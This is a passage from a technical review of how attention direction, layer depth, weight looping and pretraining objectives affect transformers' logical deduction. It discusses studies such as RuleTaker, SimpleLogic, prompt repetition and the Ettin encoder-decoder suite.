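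Newer models are still sensitive to order on some problems. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) compared performance on logical clauses in the order a program generated them with performance on the same clauses in random order. The difference was statistically significant for every type of problem, but for one type shuffling helped because it broke up misleading groups of clauses.

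*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) provides only weak evidence against this. Its problems describe a line of people through statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and ask about the two ends. Reshuffling the statements changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Rewording them (for example, "Bob is behind Amy") lowered accuracy by a further 9 points for GPT-4.1 and 11 points for GPT-5. However, the original statements were already in random order, so the test compared one random order with another, not a good order with a bad one. A model could also answer from a single statement about one of the ends, without following the chain.

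A model can represent the same premises differently depending on their order and still answer correctly. Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, gave 16 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters problems such as finding G(F(3)) from a shuffled list of function values. Each of 100 problems appeared in the same 50 orders. The more accurate models tended to represent the orders more distinctly, with rank correlations between accuracy and distinctness of 0.62 to 0.86 in the three versions of the task. The weakest correlation was no longer statistically significant after Tao controlled for model size. These are only correlations, but they suggest that a model does not need to erase the order of the premises to reason well.

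A more direct test is to change the attention mask, as other researchers have done in Gemma-based and FLAN-tuned models. For deduction, *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) used a prefix mask with two-way attention over the problem statement. The models then drew fewer false conclusions and missed fewer true ones. This is good evidence that two-way attention can help models trained specifically on deduction, even though one-way attention can solve the task in principle.

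### Questions before evidence

The clearest evidence on attention direction comes from reading comprehension. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave models a passage, a question and four answer options, with the passage either first or last. When the passage comes last, a one-way model processes the options without any information from it.

Across four tests, 21 decoder-only models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters averaged 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with it last. This gap was 14.7 points, compared with 2.3 for Flan-T5, whose encoder uses two-way attention. BERT-type models showed almost no gap, but their result is uninformative because they scored only 21–24%, where guessing gives 25%. Dream, a 7-billion-parameter model that uses two-way attention within blocks of text, is a better comparison. It scored 78–80% with the passage first, and moving the passage changed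 its accuracy by at most 1.5 points.

LogiQA, one of the four tests, consists of logical reasoning questions from a Chinese civil service examination. The decoder-only models fell from 39.1% to 33.0% on this test, while the Flan-T5 models averaged 32.9% and 32.0%. These scores are not far above guessing, which limits how large a gap could be. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, fell from 77.9% to 66.2%.

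When the passage comes last, the final token of the prompt can still attend to both the passage and the options, but the whole comparison has to happen at that token, using option vectors that contain no information from the passage. Ok and Lee note that an ideal model could compensate for this, but the models they tested did not. These models scored close to what they scored with no passage.

Further experiments support this explanation. When the researchers put the passage first but blocked the options from attending to it, average accuracy fell from 69.3% to 42.5%. When the passage came last, repeating the options after it raised accuracy by 8.2 points. Having the models write out their reasoning halved the gap between the two orders, to 7.5 points. For Gemini 3 Flash, the gap fell from 11.8 points to 2.0.

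Familiarity with the usual format could also affect accuracy. Five solved examples in the unfamiliar order raised accuracy by only 3.1 points, which suggests that the effect is small, although a few examples cannot undo what a model learned in pretraining.

### Prompts given twice

Another way to get around the mask is to give a one-way model the same prompt twice. Each token in the second copy can then attend to the whole first copy, including the words that come after that token in the prompt. According to *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026), this lets a decoder-only model work much like a two-way one.

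Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested prompt repetition on seven commercial and open models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. Without written reasoning, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 model-test combinations and significantly reduced it in none, at a lenient threshold of p < 0.1. Gains were larger when the answer options came before the question, as one would expect if the mask was the problem. The most striking gain was on finding the 25th name in a list of 50, where Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21% to 97%.

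A longer prompt also gives the model more positions to compute with. To check for this, Leviathan and colleagues added full stops instead of a second copy, and accuracy did not improve. Ordinary models benefit when the words are repeated, but they have not learned to compute with blank symbols, even though the lemma above shows that these can be enough in theory.

When the models reasoned step by step, repetition helped significantly in 5 of 28 cases, hurt in 1 and made no clear difference in 22. Models often restate parts of the problem when they reason, so they already process those parts twice. None of the tests measured deduction alone, so the size of the benefit for rule problems is uncertain.

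### The reversal curse

The reversal curse is a failure of language models to reverse facts they learned in training. In December 2023, for example, GPT-4 could name Leonhard Euler's mother, Marguerite Brucker, but could not name her son when asked who he was. Wu, Yang and Wang (2023), in *Exploring the Reversal Curse and Other Deductive Logical Reasoning*, report that BERT does not have this problem. They used invented facts that link 30 names to descriptions, such as the composer of an underwater symphony. After training in one direction, BERT (110 million parameters) scored about 99% in the other. GPT-3 (175 billion) scored close to zero, and Llama 3 (8 billion) also did poorly.

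GPT-3 and Llama 3 had to produce the missing name or description, while BERT only had to judge whether a sentence was true, so it could have scored 50% by guessing. BERT could also have learned which names appear in true sentences, without linking any name to its description, because Wu and colleagues created the false sentences by replacing the original names with 30 new ones.

Even if BERT can reverse facts, the reversal curse is not evidence that one-way models cannot deduce, because it concerns facts stored in a model's weights. Learning to predict a description from a name does not automatically teach a model to predict the name from the description. In a deduction test, by contrast, the premises are in the prompt. If a prompt mentions both Euler and his mother, a one-way model can attend to both names when it answers a question at the end. GPT-4 answered the question about Marguerite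 Brucker's son correctly when it could work from information in the prompt.

### Set operations in BERT and Llama

Wu and colleagues also ran an experiment with all the necessary information in the prompt. The models read lists of two people's friends and had to find the friends they had in common (the intersection) or the combined list (the union). After fine-tuning, BERT scored 99% on both tasks, Llama 2 scored 95% and 96%, and Llama 3 scored 97% on both. The researchers then tested the same models on three lists without further training. The table gives averages over four groups of names:

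| Task | BERT: correct lists accepted | BERT: share of accepted lists that were correct | Llama 2: exact answers | Llama 3: exact answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ∪ B ∪ C | 98.5% | 53.3% | 55.0% | 58.0% |
| A ∩ B ∩ C | 96.5% | 54.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| (A ∪ B) ∩ C | 97.3% | 51.3% | 14.8% | 14.8% |
| (A ∩ B) ∪ C | 87.0% | 52.3% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

BERT accepted correct lists far more often than Llama gave exact answers, but it also accepted most of the wrong lists that used names from the problem. If there were equal numbers of right and wrong lists, as the set-up suggests, its overall accuracy was about 52–58%, compared with 50% for guessing. It easily rejected lists with names that weren't in the problem, which suggests it was checking for repeated words. The Llama models tended to list every name they had seen, which works fairly well for a union and badly for everything else.

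Neither design had learned to combine the operations. The comparison is also confounded, since Llama 3 was about 73 times as large as BERT, had to generate its answers, and was trained without false examples. The models nearly tied on two lists and both failed on three, so the results show no clear advantage for one-way or two-way attention.

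## How many deduction steps a stack of layers can make

The attention mask determines which tokens a model can combine, and the number of layers limits how many times in a row it can combine them. Deduction requires several such steps when one conclusion depends on another. In theory, a 12-layer BERT can solve every problem of up to ten steps in a simple rule logic. In practice, BERT and T5 models trained on such problems rely partly on shortcuts, such as the number of rules, and fail on problems generated in another way. Experiments that run the same layers several times suggest that solving multi-step problems depends more on the number of layers applied than on the number of parameters.

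### Forward chaining, one step per layer

Forward chaining is a standard reasoning procedure for definite clauses. It starts from the given facts, applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new follows. A query is provable if it ends up among the facts. Each round applies all these rules at once, so a statement of proof depth 3 is first added in the third round, however many rules the problem contains.

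Zhang and colleagues showed that BERT can carry out this procedure at one round per layer. Each of their SimpleLogic problems concerns a person named Alice and uses 5 to 30 properties from a list of 150 adjectives. A problem has at most four times as many rules as properties, and each rule has one to three conditions. They proved that for a BERT with n layers, some setting of the weights solves every SimpleLogic problem of up to n − 2 steps.

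The proof constructs these weights by hand. The first layer turns each rule into a vector with four slots, three for conditions and one for the conclusion. Each slot holds a signature (numbers that identify the property) and a truth value. Rules with fewer than three conditions get dummy conditions that are always true. A fact becomes a rule with only dummy conditions, and a query Q becomes the rule "if Q then Q", which is stored at the front marker.

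Every later layer does the same two things. First, three attention heads (parallel copies of the attention operation), one per condition slot, find a conclusion slot with the same signature, preferably one marked true, and copy its truth value. The copy is only approximate: between 0.8 and 1 for a true condition, and between 0 and 0.2 otherwise. The small network after attention then adds up the three values and, if their sum is s, sets the truth value of the conclusion to

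10 × [max(0, s − 2.3) − max(0, s − 2.4)]

The network computes a logical "and" of the three conditions. When all three are true, the sum is at least 2.4 and the formula gives 1. When two are true and one is false, the sum is at most 2.2 and the formula gives 0.

We can turn the Batman example into a three-step problem by adding a third rule, that anyone friendly is popular, and asking whether Batman is popular.

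| Layer | What it does | Newly marked true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | puts the facts, rules and query into slots | kind, generous |
| 2 | applies "if kind and generous, then helpful" | helpful |
| 3 | applies "if helpful, then friendly" | friendly |
| 4 | applies "if friendly, then popular" | popular |
| 5 | copies the value of "popular" to the front marker | the query |

Three deduction steps take five layers, because one layer prepares the input and another produces the answer. Any further layers change nothing. If we delete the fact that Batman is generous, the sum for the first rule stays below 2.3, no other property becomes true, and the answer is "false" under the closed-world assumption.

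Zhang and colleagues also built this model in software, with the same dimensions as BERT-base. It solved all SimpleLogic problems of up to ten steps, the limit for 12 layers, and used only a small proportion of its parameters. The construction relies on two-way attention. A one-way model would need the premises in proof order and the query at the end, or a different method, such as the backward search described earlier.

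### More steps than layers

The theorem gives a number of steps that n layers can always perform, but they may be able to perform more. If every rule has one condition, a model can use fewer layers by joining rules, as in the earlier worked example. Joining two rules gives one that spans two steps, joining two of those gives one that spans four, and so on. Ten rounds of joining cover a chain of 1,024 steps, which would take forward chaining 1,024 rounds.

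Problems with single-condition rules can be represented as graphs, with properties as points and rules as arrows. A property is provable if a path of arrows leads to it from a fact. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that a transformer can determine whether such a path exists if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length. By their calculation, 32 layers, as in small Llama models, are enough for graphs of up to 128 points, and 80 layers, as in the 70-billion-parameter Llama, for up to 2.1 billion. These figures fit a rule of 18 layers plus two for every doubling of the number of points.

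If standard conjectures in complexity theory are true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the problem for graphs of every size. To compensate, width would have to grow faster than any power of the input length. *Depth-Width tradeoffs in Algorithmic Reasoning of Graph Tasks with Transformers* (2025) examines how much width various graph tasks require when the number of layers is fixed. Written reasoning can also overcome the limit, because every new token starts another run through the layers, but the number of written steps has to grow faster than the logarithm of the input length.

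*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact limit for a simplified transformer. With L layers and no negative weights, the model can determine which points are connected in every graph whose paths are at most 3^L steps long, but not in every graph with longer paths. Each layer triples the reach because attention can combine three pieces of a path. Suppose each position stores all points within d steps of its own point. In the next layer, a position can match any other position, up to 2d steps away, whose stored points overlap with its own. It can then copy that position's points, which extend another d steps, so its reach becomes 3d.

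Trained models of this kind behaved as predicted. Two-layer models were reliable only for points up to 9 steps apart, and three-layer models only up to 27. But the setting is easier than deduction from text because connections run in both directions, each position starts with a full list of its neighbours, and the vectors double in length with every layer.

These savings do not extend to rules with several conditions. Joining "if A then B" to "if B and C then D" gives "if A and C then D", but C still has to be proved, and a long proof can accumulate many such conditions. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a logarithmic number of layers cannot decide the satisfiability of Horn clauses, a slight extension of definite clauses, unless the complexity classes NC and P are equal, which most researchers doubt. The required number of layers therefore probably grows much faster for rule problems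 in general than for simple chains.

These limits matter little for most synthetic tests in use. SimpleLogic problems need at most six steps, and BERT-base has enough layers for ten. If a trained BERT fails on them, the cause must be what it learned.

### RuleTaker and the claim that transformers emulate reasoning

Clark and colleagues reported in 2020 that transformers can learn to reason, "or emulate reasoning", over rules written in English. Their models, called RuleTakers, were copies of RoBERTa-large, an encoder-only successor to BERT. They trained each copy on a separate dataset of 100,000 examples, and each dataset had a different maximum proof depth. The problems had up to 16 facts and 9 rules.

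| Greatest proof depth in training | Accuracy on its own test set | Accuracy at depth 3 | Accuracy at depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 99.8% | 23.1% | 12.3% |
| 2 | 99.5% | 71.1% | 37.2% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 98.5% | 97.6% |
| 5 | 99.2% | 98.8% | 99.8% |

The model trained on proofs of up to three steps could also handle proofs of five, which was the main evidence that it had learned a general procedure. Training on proofs of up to two steps was not enough for this. The models with the least training scored far below the 50% expected from guessing, so their errors were systematic. They probably treated any statement they could not derive in a step or two as false, but most of the questions that needed many steps were about statements that do follow.

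The models also solved some problems that the generator had not produced. They scored over 90% on five of six variants of two hand-written rule sets. On problems that people had rephrased in more natural English, accuracy was 66% without further training and 98% with it. Clark and colleagues claimed only that the models reliably gave the same answers as a formal reasoner, and left open whether the models were really reasoning.

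### The same logic from a different generator

The deeper test problems in the RuleTaker study came from the same program as the training problems. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote two programs that generate SimpleLogic problems in different ways:

- Rule-Priority chooses the numbers of properties, facts and rules at random, fills in random facts and rules, and then computes the answer by forward chaining.
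- Label-Priority first decides at random which properties will be true, and then chooses random facts and rules that agree with this.

Either program can produce any SimpleLogic problem. The researchers could not simply draw problems uniformly from all possible ones, because more than 99.99% of them have the maximum of 30 properties and 120 rules. They trained BERT-base on several hundred thousand examples from each program, then on both sets together. The table shows accuracy in percent by proof depth:

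| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
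| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
| Both | Label-Priority with more alternative proofs | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

At depth 6, the accuracy of BERT trained on Rule-Priority problems falls from 95.5% to 57.3% when it is tested on Label-Priority problems instead. Training on both sets does not solve this, since a small change to Label-Priority lowers accuracy to 55.2%. Forward chaining would give the right answer in all of these tests, so BERT must have learned something else.

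A shortage of layers cannot explain the pattern, because a model with too few layers would do worst on the longest proofs. The model trained on Label-Priority problems does worst on Rule-Priority problems at depth 2 and improves at greater depths.

Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that BERT "has not learned to reason" is a little too sweeping for short proofs, because the model trained on Rule-Priority problems still answers 99.3% of the other kind correctly at depth 2. It may have learned a procedure that works for a few steps and may rely on statistical patterns beyond that. But an exact procedure would have reached 100% on familiar problems, and the model scored slightly below that.

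### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

In a logic of definite clauses, an extra rule or fact can make more statements provable but never makes a provable one unprovable. The number of rules will therefore be linked to the answer in any dataset whose makers did not deliberately remove the link. In Rule-Priority, the answer is "true" for 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of problems with 80 rules.

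Many other statistics also help predict the answer. More facts make "true" more likely, while more conditions per rule make it less likely, because a rule applies only when all its conditions hold. Combinations of statistics predict the answer even better. Among Rule-Priority problems with exactly 15 facts, 90.8% of answers are "true". This rises to 97.5% when the average length of the rules and facts is also within a certain narrow range, and to 99.1% when there are also exactly 58 rules.

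The argument does not strictly apply to the half of RuleTaker's data that includes negation. There, a rule may require that some statement is not provable, so an extra fact can block a conclusion. Counts may still be informative, but the logic no longer guarantees that they are.

To test whether BERT used the number of rules to predict the answer, Zhang and colleagues built a version of the Rule-Priority data in which "true" and "false" were equally common for every number of rules up to 80. On this balanced version, the accuracy of the model trained on the original data fell from 95.5% to 88.3% at depth 6, so it had used the count. Training on the balanced data raised accuracy on Label-Priority problems at depth 6 from 57.3% to 68.1%.

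Removing one shortcut therefore helps, but removing many at once is impractical. If a share p of the problems with some feature are true, and p is above one half, balancing them without shrinking the dataset means generating at least

1 / (2(1 − p))

times as many problems. That is 5.5 times as many for the 15-fact problems above, 20 times with the restriction on length, and 56 times with the number of rules fixed as well. There are also countless features that nobody has thought of measuring.

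Problems that are too hard for a model can also lead it to learn shortcuts, as Ye and colleagues found for graphs. They trained two-layer transformers with two-way attention to predict which points are connected in random graphs of 20 points. The models got nearly every new graph of this type completely right. On graphs made of two separate chains of ten points, they got almost none completely right, and adding layers did not help. In theory, two layers can handle the longest paths in these graphs, which have 9 steps.

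This happens because some training graphs have paths too long for the model's layers to trace. On those graphs, training rewards guessing that two points with many neighbours are connected, which is usually correct. When the researchers trained only on graphs with paths short enough for the model to trace, both the simplified and the standard transformers learned the correct algorithm. This is good evidence that the right data can produce a general procedure. However, overly long paths cannot explain BERT's failure on SimpleLogic, because 12 layers are enough for all of those problems.

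### The same failure in other designs

Text-to-text models also rely on shortcuts. In the 2023 version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues report that T5 was nearly perfect on problems generated by the same program as its training data but failed badly on others. It too improved when they balanced the number of rules.

For richer logic, the best evidence comes from Schlegel, Pavlov and Pratt-Hartmann (2022), in *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?* They fine-tuned RoBERTa, XLNet and ELECTRA to decide whether a set of sentences such as "Every artist is a beekeeper" and "Some carpenter is not a dentist" is consistent. The sentences came from five fragments of English with different grammatical constructions. They measured difficulty by the length of the proof an automated prover needed to find a contradiction. The table gives average accuracy across the five fragments,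 for inconsistent sets only.

| Training problems | Short proofs (12 lines or fewer) | Long proofs (42 lines or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly easy | 93% | 68% |
| Hard only | 59% | 92% |

Having too few layers could explain why models did poorly on long proofs, but not why models trained on long proofs did poorly on short ones, because a general method for finding contradictions would most easily find those with short proofs. The models seem instead to have learned what contradictions in their training data looked like. Accuracy on consistent sets was only about 70% and 67%, so some of the high scores may also reflect a tendency to answer "inconsistent".

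Another of their experiments tested longer proofs and unfamiliar problems separately. RoBERTa, trained on specially constructed chains of two to six sentences, scored 96% on chains of up to ten. On randomly generated problems from the same fragment, it scored 54%, hardly better than guessing. As with RuleTaker, success on longer proofs did not guarantee success on problems from a different generator.

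Models can also fail on a single logical word. In *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks*, Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema (2025) trained small text-to-text transformers to find truth values that make a formula true. The transformers had six encoder layers, six decoder layers and 1.8 million parameters. For "not a, and b or c", for example, a correct answer is "a false, b true". The models solved about 94% of new formulas.

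The researchers then removed one combination of symbols at a time from the training data, mostly by rewriting formulas in an equivalent form. The transformers still did well when the missing combination was, for example, "not" applied to the variable b. They failed even on very short formulas when it was "not" applied to "and", "or" or "exclusive or", apparently because they had learned negation separately for each operator. In these cases, they often answered as if the "not" were absent.

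Langedijk and colleagues also tried replacing the encoder with either an LSTM, an older type of network that processes tokens one at a time, or a network that follows the formula's tree structure. Both did better on some of the missing combinations, but no model trained without "not (… or …)" could solve "not (a or b)". So the problem also occurs outside encoder-only models, and even without attention in the encoder.

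None of these studies tested a standard decoder-only model. The argument about counts should still apply, because such a model's last token can draw on the whole problem, including the number of rules. Determining whether decoder-only models use such shortcuts more or less than the other designs requires all three to learn from the same problems, as in the 2025 experiments by Roy and colleagues.

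### Layers against width

If deduction needs successive steps, a model with many narrow layers should do better than one with a few wide layers and the same number of parameters. A model with L layers of width d has about 12Ld² parameters without embeddings, so 24 layers of width 2,048 and 6 layers of width 4,096 both give about 1.2 billion. The two models also need about the same number of FLOPs per token, so comparing them isolates the effect of the model's shape.

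In 2024, Tian Ye and colleagues (a different team from the one that studied graphs) found that more layers helped reasoning at the same parameter count, according to *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025). Ye's team used synthetic grade-school mathematics problems, so it is uncertain how much the result tells us about logic.

Looped models offer another way to separate layers from parameters. They pass their vectors through the same block of layers several times, which adds processing stages without adding parameters. *Looped Actor* (2026) traces the idea to the Universal Transformer of 2018. The hand-built BERT described above is almost a looped model, because all its layers after the first share the same weights.

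Saunshi and colleagues compared looped models with two kinds of ordinary model. One had the same parameters but no repetition, and the other had as many distinct layers as the looped model had passes. They first tested the models on three synthetic tasks, without written reasoning. In the task closest to deduction, the model hops backwards through a string of letters 32 times, and each hop depends on the previous one.

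| Task | One layer, used once | One layer, repeated | Distinct layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 32 three-digit numbers | 0.0% | 99.6% (12 passes) | 100% (12 layers) |
| 32 hops through a string (guessing: 25%) | 49.0% | 99.5% (6 passes) | 99.6% (6 layers) |
| Symbolic mathematics problems (guessing: 14%) | 24.5% | 73.2% (8 passes) | 73.2% (8 layers) |

A single repeated layer did as well as 6 to 12 distinct ones. The hopping result also shows that trained models can make more than one step per layer, since six passes were enough for 32 hops. This fits the theory that the number of layers needed for a simple chain grows with the logarithm of its length.

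The researchers then trained decoder-only language models on 250 billion tokens of ordinary text. The largest had 24 distinct layers and 1 billion parameters. These are some of the average scores, in percent:

| Distinct layers | Passes | Questions from memory | Questions about a given text | Mathematics word problems | Variable chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
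| 12 | 1 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 | 2 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 4 | 6 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

The variable chains are short problems such as "a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b, d=?". A model with four layers repeated six times did better on these than one with 24 distinct layers, but much worse on questions it had to answer from memory. Parameters seem to matter most for storing facts, and repeated processing seems to matter most for working with information in the prompt.

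This comparison has two weaknesses as evidence about layers. Repetition adds computation as well as layers, so the gains over a model with the same parameters could come from either. The variable chains also need at most one or two steps, so even four layers should be enough. The advantage over the 24-layer model, which runs just as many layers, must therefore come from weight sharing.

Another experiment supports this. Saunshi and colleagues trained the 24-layer model with a penalty that made each block of four layers similar to the next. A strong penalty raised the model's score from 29.3% to 36.4% on mathematics and from 47.5% to 57.2% on variable chains, without changing its number of layers or parameters or how well it predicted text. A weak penalty, however, lowered the score on variable chains to 42.5%.

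Shared weights might help because the model has to learn a reasoning step only once and can then repeat it, while an ordinary transformer has to learn the step again in each layer where it may be needed. *Inside the Loop* (2026) cites several studies in which ordinary transformers spread a step-by-step search over their layers and struggled to learn it.

Larger experiments have found similar benefits. *Looped World Models* (2026) reports that Ouro, a family of looped language models, matches ordinary models with two to three times as many parameters. According to *Tying the Loop* (2026), Ouro and ordinary models both store about 2 bits of facts per parameter, but Ouro is at least as good at combining facts over several steps. The paper also describes Parcae, a 770-million-parameter looped model that matches an ordinary 1.3-billion-parameter transformer trained on the same data. The parameter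 count therefore understates the computation behind each answer in looped models, though it overstates it in mixture-of-experts models.

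## Pretraining objectives and data

Two models with the same number of layers and parameters may have been trained on different tasks and very different amounts of text. When researchers train encoder-only and decoder-only models on the same text, the encoders are better at judging whether one sentence follows from another, and the decoders are better at most tasks that involve continuing a text. Masked diffusion models use two-way attention and can also generate text. They beat next-token models of the same size by a wide margin on Sudoku and similar puzzles, largely because they can fill in the easiest part of an answer first.

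### Learning from one sentence

The sentence "Batman is kind and generous so he is helpful." has ten tokens if each word and the full stop count as one. In causal language modelling, the model predicts every token after the first from the tokens before it, so this sentence gives nine predictions. For example, the model predicts "kind" from "Batman is", and "helpful" from "Batman is kind and generous so he is".

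In masked language modelling at a rate of 30%, software blanks out three tokens at random, for example:

Batman is ___ and generous ___ he is ___ .

The model predicts the three missing words from the seven tokens that remain. It can use "generous" and "he is" to predict "kind", which a causal model cannot do. But it has to predict "helpful" without "kind", because both are missing. The model uses the seven visible tokens as context and makes no predictions for them.

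Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, write the two losses, which training tries to make small, as

causal loss = −Σ_t log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

masked loss = −Σ_{i∈M} log p(x_i | x_M)

where M is the set of blanked positions and x_M is the text with those positions blanked out. Each term is zero if the model gives the correct token a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls.

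BERT's developers masked 15% of tokens, and newer encoders often use 30%. A causal model predicts every token, so it gets three to seven times as many predictions from the same text with about the same compute. Raising the masking rate gives more predictions but leaves less context for each one. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tried rates from 20% to 50% and found that the best rate depended on the model's size and the test.

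### The corpus gap

The models differ even more in their training text than in their training task. The figures below come from the developers' papers, except for BERT's token count, which Raffel and colleagues estimated.

| Model | Main content | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | books and English Wikipedia | about 137 billion |
| T5 | filtered English web pages, with most code removed | about 1 trillion |
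| Llama 3 | web text; about a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code | about 15 trillion |
| Qwen3 | text in 119 languages, including synthetic mathematics and code | about 36 trillion |

Qwen3 processed about 260 times as many tokens as BERT. The content of the data may matter as much as the amount, because mathematics and code contain many examples of step-by-step inference, and BERT's corpus had little of either.

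A difference in the amount of pretraining data can reverse which architecture performs better. *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?* (2026) compared models that turn a sentence into a single vector, for uses such as search. An encoder trained from scratch beat a matched decoder, even though the decoder switched to two-way attention for its final training. But a decoder pretrained on roughly 10 trillion tokens usually beat an encoder pretrained on 10 or 20 billion. One exception was Japanese retrieval at 0.5 billion parameters, where the encoder won with a thousandth of the text.

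### The Ettin suite

Weller and colleagues trained encoders and decoders on the same data in Ettin, the suite of paired models mentioned earlier. The models come in six sizes, from 7 layers in the smallest to 28 in the two largest. Pretraining had three phases: 1.7 trillion tokens of mixed text, 250 billion tokens of better-filtered text with longer documents, and 50 billion tokens from the best sources. In the main phase, about 70% of the text came from web crawls, 15% was code and 1.4% was mathematics. The 1-billion-parameter models received only a third of the training, about 667 billion tokens, because the researchers ran short of computing time.

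The encoders were trained with 30% of tokens masked, reduced to 15% in the last phase, so they made about 0.6 trillion predictions, compared with 2 trillion for the decoders.

Both the encoders and the decoders in the suite compare well with other models, which makes it less likely that the shared recipe suits one design better. The 150-million-parameter encoder averaged 88.9 on GLUE, against 88.4 for ModernBERT, a strong encoder of the same size. The largest decoder averaged 59.0 on ten standard tests, against 56.6 for Llama 3.2 1B.

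The researchers also trained the finished models on the opposite task for another 50 billion tokens (about a third of that for the largest). The table gives accuracy on MNLI after fine-tuning. In MNLI, a model classifies a premise as supporting a second sentence, contradicting it or doing neither.

| Parameters | Encoder | Decoder | Decoder retrained as encoder | Encoder retrained as decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
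| 17 million | 79.5 | 77.6 | 77.7 | 78.8 |
| 32 million | 83.4 | 80.4 | 80.9 | 82.6 |
| 68 million | 87.0 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 85.8 |
| 150 million | 89.2 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 86.8 |
| 400 million | 91.3 | 88.2 | 87.6 | 89.4 |
| 1 billion | 91.8 | 89.9 | 89.0 | 90.5 |

The encoder leads at every size, by 2 to 4 points. The 150-million-parameter encoder scores 89.2 and the 400-million-parameter decoder scores 88.2, so on this test the choice of mask and training task mattered more than a 2.6-fold increase in size.

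Mask and task both change between the first two columns, so comparing them cannot show which one helps. The set-up implies that each retrained model was fine-tuned with the mask of its last training phase. If so, the encoders retrained as decoders had one-way attention and still beat the ordinary decoders at every size, while the decoders retrained as encoders had two-way attention and gained almost nothing or lost a little. The long first phase of training therefore seems to have mattered more for MNLI than the final mask.

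MNLI is one of the looser tests of reasoning, since world knowledge matters and few of its problems need a chain of steps. The models may also have been trained on similar problems, because instruction data from the FLAN collection, which includes tasks of this type, made up 1.0% of the "pretraining" text in the main phase and 5.4% in the last. Both models in a pair were trained on the same instruction data, so it does not explain the gap between them, but neither model's results show what pretraining on plain text alone would achieve.

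### Where the decoders lead

On ten tests usually given to decoders, the decoders had the higher average at every size, and their lead grew from 1.3 points at 17 million parameters to 8.3 at 1 billion. The researchers improvised a way for the encoders to answer by putting three blanks at the end of the text, having the model fill in the first one, and repeating this for each new token. Some of the decoders' lead may come from this procedure, because the encoders had never been trained to generate text.

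Weller and colleagues point out an exception to the average result. On ARC, a multiple-choice science test, the 400-million-parameter encoder scored 35.6 and the decoder 33.6. The encoder's lead shrank steadily from 7.0 points at 17 million parameters to 2.0 at 400 million, and at 1 billion the decoder led by 39.7 to 37.3. Most ARC questions have four options, so many of these scores are close to guessing. The paper also says encoders win on SciQ, another science test, but its separate results for decoders give the 400-million-parameter model 91.8, compared with 65.6 for the encoder. Two columns appear to have been swapped in the later table.

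For harder tests, the paper compares the 1-billion-parameter decoder with the encoder retrained as a decoder:

| Test | Decoder | Encoder retrained as decoder |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics, written answers) | 32.0 | 18.9 |
| A subset of MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) | 27.0 | 37.0 |

As in the rest of the suite, masked training led to better results on choosing an answer, and causal training on writing one. This is weak evidence about reasoning. The retrained model was trained on causal prediction for only about 17 billion tokens, compared with 667 billion for the decoder, so its lower GSM8K score is not surprising. On the MMLU subset, the decoder scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so the test may measure whether a model has learned to handle multiple-choice questions at all.

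### Starting from a causal model

Many developers now build encoders by further training a pretrained decoder to predict masked tokens. This worked badly in Ettin, but Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, working at the same time, found that it worked better than masked training alone.

One study initially trained 38 models with 210 million, 610 million or 1 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of educational web text. All of them used two-way attention during fine-tuning, whatever mask they had used before, so differences between them come from pretraining. MNLI accuracy at the three sizes was 78.7%, 82.6% and 84.4% after masked pretraining with 40% of tokens masked, and 74.6%, 75.5% and 71.9% after causal pretraining. The gap is larger than in Ettin, perhaps because the causal models first used two-way attention in fine-tuning, which lasted at most 1,000 steps.

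Causal training was nevertheless ahead at the start. These are MNLI scores for the 610-million-parameter models during pretraining:

| Tokens so far | Masked | Causal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 45.9 | 51.9 |
| 12 billion | 56.9 | 66.8 |
| 24 billion | 73.4 | 69.8 |
| 47 billion | 79.4 | 73.9 |
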